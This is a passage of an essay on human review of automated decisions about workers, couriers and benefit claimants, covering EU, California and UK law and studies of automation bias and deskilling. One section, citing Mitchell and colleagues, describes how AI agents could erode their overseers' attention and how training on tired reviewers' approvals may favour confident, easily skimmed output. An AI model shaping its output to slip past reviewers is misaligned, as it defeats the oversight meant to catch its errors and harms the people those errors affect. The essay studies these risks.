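The EU AI Act covers many more workplaces but has different requirements. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

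Neither Article requires a person to judge each application or dismissal. Suppose an employer's software ranks 10,000 job applicants. The employer could comply by appointing a few trained people to watch the rankings and correct them where necessary, even if they never opened most of the applications. The Act therefore requires a person on the loop. The Platform Work Directive goes further and requires a person in the loop, at least for suspensions and dismissals.

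The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring and public benefits as well as employment, so it protects people whom the platform rules do not cover. But it applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. That definition may exclude a program that only follows fixed rules written by people, and Robodebt was little more than such a program. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether or not the system counts as AI.

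Employers also have more time to comply than the original Act allowed. The Council adopted amendments on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, dismissal, credit and benefits.

In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. Such a law could give the warehouse employee something like the courier's right to a human decision. But Parliament can't introduce the bill itself, and no EU law of this kind is in force yet. For now, employees who don't work for platforms must rely on national employment law and on Article 22, despite the difficulties with the word "solely" in that article.

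### California's two levels of reliance

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) tries to deal with those difficulties by distinguishing two degrees of reliance on software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to a summary in the National Law Review, employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on its output, they must direct a person to corroborate the decision.

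The law covers software that produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. Productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer ratings could all qualify. A reviewer may corroborate the output with the data behind it or other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, samples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.

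This specifies the person's duties in more detail than Article 22 does, but the word "or" weakens it. Suppose a warehouse scanner loses its connection for 40 minutes a day, so the software records an employee as idle. A reviewer could open the scanner's log, see the same 40 minutes and conclude that the data support the low score, though she would have confirmed only that the software copied the log correctly. To discover the fault, she would need to ask the employee or look at the parcels he packed, which the law permits but apparently doesn't require.

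An employer that relied primarily on the software must tell the employee so in a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must also state that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, so the review has to come before the announcement. The employee can then ask for a description of his own data. Unlike the platform directive, the law as the National Law Review describes it does not give him a second human review if he disagrees.

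The legislature did not define "primarily relies". A manager who looks at a productivity score, reads one old evaluation and dismisses the employee might claim that the score was only one factor. If that claim succeeded, the employer would not have to corroborate the score, give notice or describe the data. The National Law Review predicts litigation over the phrase's meaning.

The law partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used an automated system for the decision. The employer then has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This puts employees in a considerably better position than the Uber drivers, because the employer has the records. But someone must first show that the system was used, and an employee who never received a notice may not know that a score existed.

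The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing the act, since it doesn't itself give employees a right to sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review took half an hour and the reviewer cost $60 an hour, the employer would save $30 by skipping it. Considering only the penalty, skipping reviews would save money on average if the chance of a citation were below 6%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping riskier. Employees may also try to bring claims under another California statute that lets them enforce the labor code on the state's behalf.

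The act covers only discipline and dismissal, so it does not help job applicants whom software rejects or employees whose hours software cuts for other reasons. Its duties fall on employers, which probably excludes couriers and drivers who work as independent contractors. Unions can also waive the requirements in a collective agreement, if the agreement does so explicitly, sets the terms of work and protects members against algorithmic discrimination. A union might reasonably give up the statutory review in exchange for a better one of its own.

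### The veto and the privacy rules

The act is narrower than SB 7, a bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers about a much wider range of tools. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that automated systems could harm workers but objected that the notices were unfocused and would burden even businesses that used harmless software. He also thought the restrictions on employers were too broad, and pointed to new state privacy rules that already addressed some of the same concerns.

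The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that workers should not have to answer to software that can't take account of an injury or a family emergency. That concern applies to small decisions about hours as well as to dismissals. Newsom's objection also has some force, because requiring a notice for every scheduling program would produce so many notices that employees might stop reading them. SB 947 addresses his objection by requiring notice only after serious decisions, which leaves smaller ones uncovered.

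The California Privacy Protection Agency's privacy rules fill some of the gaps. They cover significant decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments, dismissal, credit and housing. They also apply to independent contractors. A business that uses software to replace human decision-making must tell people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Under one exception, the business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

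These rules apply only if no person was sufficiently involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so someone who clicks "approve" on a score without looking at anything else would not count. This definition is stricter than the corroboration duty in SB 947, under which the software's own data may be enough. But the privacy rules don't cover public agencies or many small businesses, so a Californian who loses a benefit can't rely on them.

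### Britain's exchange

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with a looser rule but a stricter definition of a solely automated decision. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone assessing this has to consider how far profiling determined the result. A platform therefore can't avoid the rules by using a reviewer who only approves decisions.

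The act allows most significant automated decisions that the old law would have prohibited, but organisations must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The general restriction remains only where the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health. For the British courier, this means a person mostly gets involved after the suspension, when the courier asks.

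If a platform may openly let software decide, it has less reason to pretend that a person did, and regulators can more easily find and count the automated decisions. This is an argument for both the exchange and the Commission's proposal. But the exchange only works for the courier if the later review is quick and competent. If software suspends a courier and a person reinstates them three weeks later, the courier has still lost three weeks of income.

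### What a nominal reviewer is worth

The table sets out how the rules differ.

| Law | Decisions | When a person comes in | What the person must do | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Before effect, or afterwards on request if an exception applies | The Article doesn't define this | People whose case a person really decided |
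| Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending accounts, and equally harmful decisions | Before effect, and again on request | Take the decision, then give a reasoned reply to a challenge | Workers outside platforms |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, including recruitment, dismissal, credit and benefits | While the system is in use | Watch the system and step in where necessary | People affected by software that isn't AI |
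| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Before effect | Corroborate the output if the employer primarily relied on it | Applicants and probably independent contractors |
| California's privacy rules | Significant decisions without enough human involvement | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Analyse the output and other information, with authority to change the result | People dealing with public agencies or small businesses |
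| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards, on request | Intervene when the person asks | People whose case had meaningful involvement |

An organisation can avoid rules that apply only to fully automated decisions by adding a person, and it pays least if that person does very little. One employee could approve the delivery platform's 2,000 daily flags in about two and a quarter hours at four seconds each, whereas spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 42 people for a full working day. If both arrangements take the platform outside the rule, it saves about 41 salaries by choosing the four-second approvals, which are useless as a check.

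The couriers may then be worse off than if the platform had no reviewer. Under the GDPR, a platform that openly relied on the contract exception would have to let a suspended courier contest the decision and reach a person. If a reviewer spends four seconds on each decision and catches nothing, the platform can still claim that a person already decided and that those rights therefore don't apply.

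The Amsterdam court, the UK act and California's privacy rules address this gap by considering the quality of the person's involvement. In principle, this removes the reward, but someone still has to find out what happened in each case, and the organisation holds the evidence. SB 947's burden of proof helps, but an employer could respond with a log of opened files, which is weak evidence that anyone judged them. Results from a seeded test would be much better evidence, though none of these laws requires an organisation to produce them.

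The more promising approach is to grant a right to review regardless of how automated the decision was. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive covers decisions that software merely supported, so a platform can't avoid giving a courier a proper reply by adding a nominal reviewer. Article 10 is still somewhat open to pretence, because an employee who approves a suspension without reading the file may appear on paper to be the human being who made the decision.

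The drawback of a wide rule is that it covers a great deal of ordinary management. Nearly every dismissal now involves some software, if only an attendance record, so Newsom's complaint about harmless tools would apply more strongly. A legislature could limit the burden by requiring review according to what the person stands to lose, such as a job, an account or a month's pay, regardless of how the organisation reached the decision. Someone whom a manager dismissed without using a computer would then be entitled to the same review, which is roughly what employment law in many countries already tries to provide.

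## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Laws that require a person to make or review a decision assume that the person will notice when the software is wrong. The results of two large hiring experiments seem to contradict each other, but neither group of participants protected applicants from a biased system. Professionals in one experiment mostly disregarded the software's advice, while people recruited online for the other copied even severely biased advice about 90% of the time.

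### Advice that professionals mostly ignored

The EDPS cites the first experiment, a Joint Research Centre study, for its finding that people followed fair and unfair advice equally often. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) explain that they first paid more than 500 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which each person received money and decided how much to return. The adding task stood in for job performance, and the game for repaying a loan.

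The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the main experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from the fair model, and 477 had advice from the generic one. The advice was a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told the people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well.

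Published accounts differ on how much the professionals relied on the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a summary from the Joint Research Centre, says they "largely" ignored it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a later summary, says they were just as likely to follow an AI system programmed for fairness as one that was not. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases.

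The results in the full paper mostly support "largely ignored" as the better description. Even when the AI had graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They would have reached 55% by following the AI on one choice in ten and tossing a coin for the rest. The later summary is also accurate but easy to misread, because people who pay little attention to either system are as likely to follow one as the other. Gaudeul and colleagues call the participants' behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice even when it is good, and say they did not observe automation bias.

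Even so, the advice changed whom participants favoured. Participants without AI favoured women and Germans. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and participants who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The advice influenced each choice only slightly, but it nearly always favoured men, which was enough to reverse the preference for women.

Most participants would also have earned significantly more if they had followed either model's advice every time. Those who received advice earned no more than those who didn't, and they took on some of the generic model's bias.

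### Advice that people copied

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the second experiment, a University of Washington study of 528 people in the United States recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and was included to disguise the study's purpose and to check whether participants were paying attention.

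Participants did this four times, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased, and severely biased advice in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, and severely biased advice recommended both candidates from the same group. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias, and based the moderate level on how real language models had ranked résumés.

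The researchers discarded any round in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. In every remaining round, the participant had chosen two people from one group and one from the other, so the results show how often white candidates got the majority. These are the figures for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
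|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, participants followed the AI's severe bias about 85% of the time. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's for either kind of job. They resisted a little only when the bias was severe.

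Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted a long way towards non-white candidates when severely biased advice favoured those candidates for high-status jobs. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming, but it suggests that an employer can't rely on reviewers to resist biased advice just because they say they're sceptical of the software.

### Why the two groups behaved so differently

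In both experiments, someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about half the time, so the gap between 55% and 90% is a real difference in behaviour. But the two designs differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The most important difference is probably whether participants had a basis for choosing other than the advice. In the Washington experiment, the four serious candidates were equally good by design, so even a participant who read every résumé carefully had no job-related reason to leave out one rather than another, and the advice broke the tie. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in education, income and interview score. Before making any choices, the professionals had also stated which characteristics mattered to them and seen their answers in a table. They therefore had grounds for disagreeing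 with the AI, though these were often poor.

The Washington experiment, including its 90% figure, is good evidence that people who check applications one at a time will pass on a system's discrimination. It is weaker evidence about errors that are visible in the file, such as a qualification that the software failed to read. Every candidate the AI recommended deserved an interview, so a careful reader could not have found a mistake in any single recommendation. The fault was in the pattern. Each participant saw moderately biased advice only once, and a 74% preference for white candidates shows up only over many recommendations. A working recruiter sees hundreds and has a better chance of noticing, though probably only if someone counts the recommendations by race.

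Several other differences probably widened the gap:

- **Warning.** The Joint Research Centre told people that the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The Washington researchers kept participants unaware that the study was about bias.
- **Pay.** The professionals' earnings depended on whom they chose, while the Washington participants got a flat $8.65. This should have made the professionals more willing to follow the models, which would have earned most of them more, so it makes their reluctance more striking.
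- **Time.** The Washington participants had less than a minute per résumé. Wilson, Sim and colleagues chose the limit to resemble real screening.
- **Attention.** In 15% of the original rounds, participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Since the researchers removed these rounds, the 90% comes from the more attentive part of the sample.

The evidence is mixed on whether professionals are harder to sway. Hiring experience made no clear difference in the Washington experiment. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI sometimes accepted its inconsistent recommendations.

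Neither experiment produces a detection rate. That would require outputs that were definitely wrong, and reviewers who could have found out.

### A hotline with miscalculated scores

Records from real employers might provide such cases, but Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the Washington study, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to get. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), an older field study of a different kind of work, comes closer because it examined what happened when a public agency's software went wrong by accident.

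In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier contact with welfare services and criminal history. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

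A fault in the database queries turned certain inputs into zeros, so some of the scores on the screen differed from those the model should have produced. Most of the differences were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. But they did not always follow it, especially when it underestimated the risk. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

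Later events support many of these corrections. When social workers investigated families in that middle range, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the other cases.

Workers did less well when the tool overestimated the risk. They overruled it by not investigating 43% of the cases that it had marked as mandatory by mistake, but they also overruled it in 34% of all the cases that it marked as mandatory. Most of the 43% therefore came from a general willingness to overrule the tool, and only a small part came from an ability to tell wrong marks from right ones.

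A wrongly suspended courier is like the family whose risk the tool overestimated, in that the software has raised an alarm and the reviewer has to find grounds for dismissing it. That may be harder than noticing a danger the software missed, because a caller who describes a hungry child gives the worker something definite to act on, whereas nothing in a call proves that a family is safe. The worker may also fear the consequences of dismissing a case that turns out badly. But people don't always err towards caution. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges, who tended to discount recommended sentences that were mistakenly too high but follow recommendations for violent offences that were too low.

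De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons the workers did as well as they did. The workers had heard the allegation themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool had read them wrongly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't test any of these explanations and wonder whether people who started the job after the tool was introduced would do as well.

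The first explanation also fits the hiring experiments. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models and the professionals the same facts about the applicants, so the professionals could disagree with the AI's judgement but could not check its facts.

### Better than whom?

People who decide without software also make mistakes and discriminate, and defenders of automation reasonably argue that this should be taken into account. In the Joint Research Centre study, the professionals who worked without AI preferred some applicants because of their gender and nationality. Wilson, Sim and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Software can sometimes do better. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening reduced the gender gap in interview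 invitations by almost two-thirds, compared with recruiters who read the CVs themselves.

Studies should therefore compare the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured all three. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

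On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when deciding whether to uphold a suspension.

The results behind this average differ widely between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When people sorted pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On average across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people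 were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less secure than the first because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. People did the earlier review by hand, but AI agents carried out this one, including the search and the extraction of figures, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

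This is a problem for the argument that human review improves accuracy. As systems improve, they will outperform reviewers on more tasks, and those are the tasks where reviewers tend to make the results worse.

But accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm to people's livelihoods than others. On the delivery platform, the reviewer who lifts suspensions more readily clears 166 honest couriers a day, but also 308 dishonest ones. This raises the number of errors from 200 with the system alone to 342, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 83%. She would count as a loss in a meta-analysis based on accuracy, but she is worth having if suspending an honest courier is at least about twice as bad as reinstating a dishonest one.

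A biased AI can also make discrimination more consistent across recruiters. In the Washington experiment, participants without advice had no significant overall preference for either group, but biased AI advice pushed participants toward the same group. An applicant whom one prejudiced recruiter rejects unfairly may do better with another whose prejudices differ, but if every recruiter follows the same biased tool, the applicant will keep being rejected for the same reason.

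So the reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human decisions are fairer, but it doesn't support the claim that a reviewer makes biased software safe. An organisation that says its system is better than the people it replaced should have to show figures for all three arrangements, broken down by the kind of error and by who suffers it.

### What might make reviewers better

The Washington study is widely quoted for a remedy for bias, which is to have people take an implicit association test before they screen résumés. The test measures how quickly people link words or pictures, in this case race with social status, and employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took the test before screening, and others took it afterwards. According to the University of Washington, bias dropped by 13% among those who took it first.

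In the paper, participants who took the test before choosing candidates picked Black and Hispanic candidates about 13% more often for high-status jobs, and Asian candidates about 13% less often for low-status jobs. Both differences go against the stereotype. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons between the two groups was significant. The effect also covered choices across all the rounds, including those without advice, so it doesn't show that people followed the biased advice less closely. The test takes only five minutes, so it may be worth trying again, but an employer shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

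Researchers have studied explanations far more, with uncertain results. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither giving explanations nor stating the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 review, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI's output came with explanations. This result was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

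Even if the newer finding holds, explanations may not help the people whose cases the system gets wrong. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person working alone is right in 80. If an explanation persuades that person to accept every output, her score rises to 90, but she catches none of the system's ten errors. To find out whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, researchers would have to report results separately for the cases the system got wrong.

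De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the hotline, where the tool showed a score without reasons. Workers might have noticed the false zeros if they had seen a list of the inputs, but the list might also have looked so complete that they stopped opening the original records.

Another proposal is to have reviewers judge each case before they see the system's output, so that the output can't shape how they read the file. Neither hiring experiment tested this. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study stated their general preferences first and then showed unusual independence, but because all of them stated their preferences first, we can't tell whether doing so made a difference. A platform could test the idea on its own reviewers by hiding the reason for the flag in half of the seeded cases until the reviewer has recorded a view. Judging cases this way would take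 longer, because reviewers could no longer deal with a case by glancing at the score.

There is slightly more evidence for dividing up the work. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 review, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's was final. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task. These showed a gain over whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily have been chance. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts, again only as an association. On the delivery platform, software might compare location records while a person speaks to the courier and the restaurant. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed would probably welcome such a division, because they thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular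 circumstances and "soft" qualities. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

The most reliable improvement in the Washington experiment came from changing the advice itself. With neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates for high-status jobs about equally often, without having to notice or resist biased advice. Fair advice had less effect on the Joint Research Centre's professionals, who stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans.

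## Why does human review weaken over time?

Participants in the two hiring experiments made at most 12 choices each, while a platform's reviewer may judge dozens of cases a day for years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why someone in such a job might get worse at it. She wrote about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the work because they consider people unreliable, but they still have a person watch the equipment and take over when it fails. That person rarely runs the plant any more, so he is out of practice when he has to take over. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors rely on skills they learned by running the plant by hand, and their successors won't have those skills.

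In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her idea to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge that oversight requires. Their position paper reports no new experiment. It cites experienced developers who assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from people who found checking an AI's work tedious. These people were mostly using AI for their own tasks, not reviewing decisions about somebody else's income, so the evidence does not establish that oversight itself wears down the overseer's abilities.

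Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and reviewers will then find even less to object to. This is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

The argument is strongest for AI agents, because following dozens of rapid steps is much harder than checking one flag on a courier's account. Whether ordinary human review weakens in the same way depends on several separate causes, some better supported by evidence than others.

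### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias has several causes. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people handle routine decisions with quick rules of thumb and don't easily switch to slower analysis mid-task. They are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, and they take more shortcuts when they are overloaded. Some of these shortcuts are poor, such as assuming that text is accurate because it is fluent or has citations. People who must keep approving an agent's requests can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

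A reviewer can reasonably accept most outputs of a system that is usually right, but with experience she may gradually start accepting the wrong ones too. After finding nothing wrong in hundreds of files, she may stop opening the records behind them and miss evidence that should have changed her mind.

A reviewer may not notice that her own checking has weakened. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI. They overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions. One said she could "almost blindly" advance applicants whom an AI agent had approved, yet she still felt in control because she was the one responsible. Another saw no need to double-check which applicants her software filtered out.

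The recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise the interviews. One said that people very rarely went back to the full transcripts. A recruiter who compares an AI-written summary with an AI-written scoring guide has little independent evidence for disagreeing with the AI. One director found that his team had ranked candidates inappropriately because they hadn't noticed that an item in their scoring guide didn't belong there.

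These interviews show how recruiters can feel in control while checking very little. Surati and colleagues spoke to each person only once, and only to people who already used the tools, so the interviews can't establish how common this is or whether it gets worse over time.

Other staff are harder to sway. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme risk scores but disregarded those in the middle. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, partly because they knew the tool lacked context. Discussing cases with colleagues may also have helped, since it is harder to defer to a score without thinking when someone asks for your reasons.

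### Looking for errors that seldom come

Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A reviewer has a similar problem if almost every file she opens is in order, though the half-hour limit may not apply to her because she is working through files rather than watching a quiet control panel.

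The delivery platform would need 42 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of its 2,000 daily flags. If 200 of those flags were wrong, each reviewer would see about five cases against innocent couriers a day. If only 20 were wrong, each reviewer would see roughly one every two days.

Even if she never got bored, she would miss a larger share of errors as they became rarer. When 10% of flags are wrong, the odds against a flag being wrong are 9 to 1. When 1% are wrong, the odds are 99 to 1. To be as confident as before that a courier is innocent, she now needs evidence that favours innocence over guilt 11 times as strongly. A lost location signal and a plausible story might have been enough under the old system but not under the new one. She is right to be more cautious, but she will clear a smaller share of the innocent couriers she sees. In signal detection terms, her criterion *c* rises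 while her sensitivity *d′* stays the same.

### Losing the skill

Skill can also decline when software does part of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors who regularly used AI found precancerous growths in the bowel without it. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they had used AI and in 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) means they found growths in about a fifth fewer patients.

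The change happened within months. The four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, and the study ended in March 2022, as Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, or they may have become used to waiting for the AI's signal and looked less carefully without it. The difference hardly matters to a patient whose growth the doctor misses, but it matters to an employer because a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

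The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The patients before and after could have differed, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. There is also contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Trials have repeatedly found that AI increases detection while doctors are using it, according to a press release on Scimex, so patients may benefit overall even if their doctors become worse without it.

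Recruiters told Surati and colleagues about similar losses. Some had become reluctant to read résumés themselves. One used AI to write technical screening questions and said she was only "reading from a prompter", although she would have learned more from proper training. The problem seemed worst among junior staff, one of whom worried about whether she could do her job without ChatGPT. But others had learned new skills from AI, such as writing spreadsheet formulas. The recruiters were describing their own abilities, which nobody tested.

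The juniors' difficulties fit Bainbridge's warning about successors. The call workers at the Allegheny County hotline, who often noticed when the tool had underestimated a child's risk, had learned to judge cases before the county introduced it. A reviewer hired after a platform automates its fraud checks may never have investigated a courier from scratch, and approving flags all day is a poor way to learn how.

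### The price of disagreeing

A skilled and attentive reviewer may still go along with the software if disagreeing takes more work or seems riskier than agreeing. Counsellors in Poland's employment services had to type a justification whenever they changed a job seeker's category, and the software warned them that it recorded all such changes. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 ministry document according to which counsellors changed only 0.58% of classifications. A later estimate is higher but still below 4%.

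Nearly half the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a category at least once, so they apparently knew they could. Accuracy is also unlikely to explain why they agreed with the algorithm more than 99% of the time, because the ministry had tuned the formula to put fixed shares of people into each category, not to predict who would find work. According to an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

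AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and feared repercussions from supervisors if they changed one and someone later questioned it. Automation bias is unlikely to be the main explanation, since many offices had a low opinion of the system. About a third of unemployed people ended up in the lowest category, which excluded them from most forms of help, and they had no right to appeal.

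The low override rate understates how much influence counsellors had. They decided how to phrase the interview questions and which of the preset answers to tick, and they didn't have to justify either. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, for example, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" instead, or make sure the person ended up in the lowest category whatever the score. Job seekers could not see or correct the answers. By discouraging open disagreement, the ministry may have pushed counsellors towards discretion that was much harder to check.

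The Polish figure doesn't show that review weakened over time, because it dates from soon after the system was introduced, and disagreeing with the system was burdensome from the first day. Review could still weaken as a result, because counsellors who almost never overrule a system get little practice at building a case against it.

### Taking the blame

When something goes wrong, the reviewer may be blamed for a result she had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The recruiter who forwarded applicants almost blindly had in effect put herself in this position by accepting responsibility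 for decisions she hadn't examined.

Blaming reviewers for mistakes could weaken review in two ways. A reviewer who expects to be blamed will prefer decisions that are easy to defend, and "the system recommended it" is usually a better defence than "I believed the courier". The organisation also learns less from its failures. If the platform dismisses a reviewer who approved a wrongful suspension and gives her successor the same screen and targets, it loses an experienced person without fixing the cause of the mistake.

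Elish's idea explains where responsibility ends up but does not measure how blame changes reviewers' work, so both effects remain conjectures. Green (2022) proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, and then obtain democratic approval.

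### When the system improves

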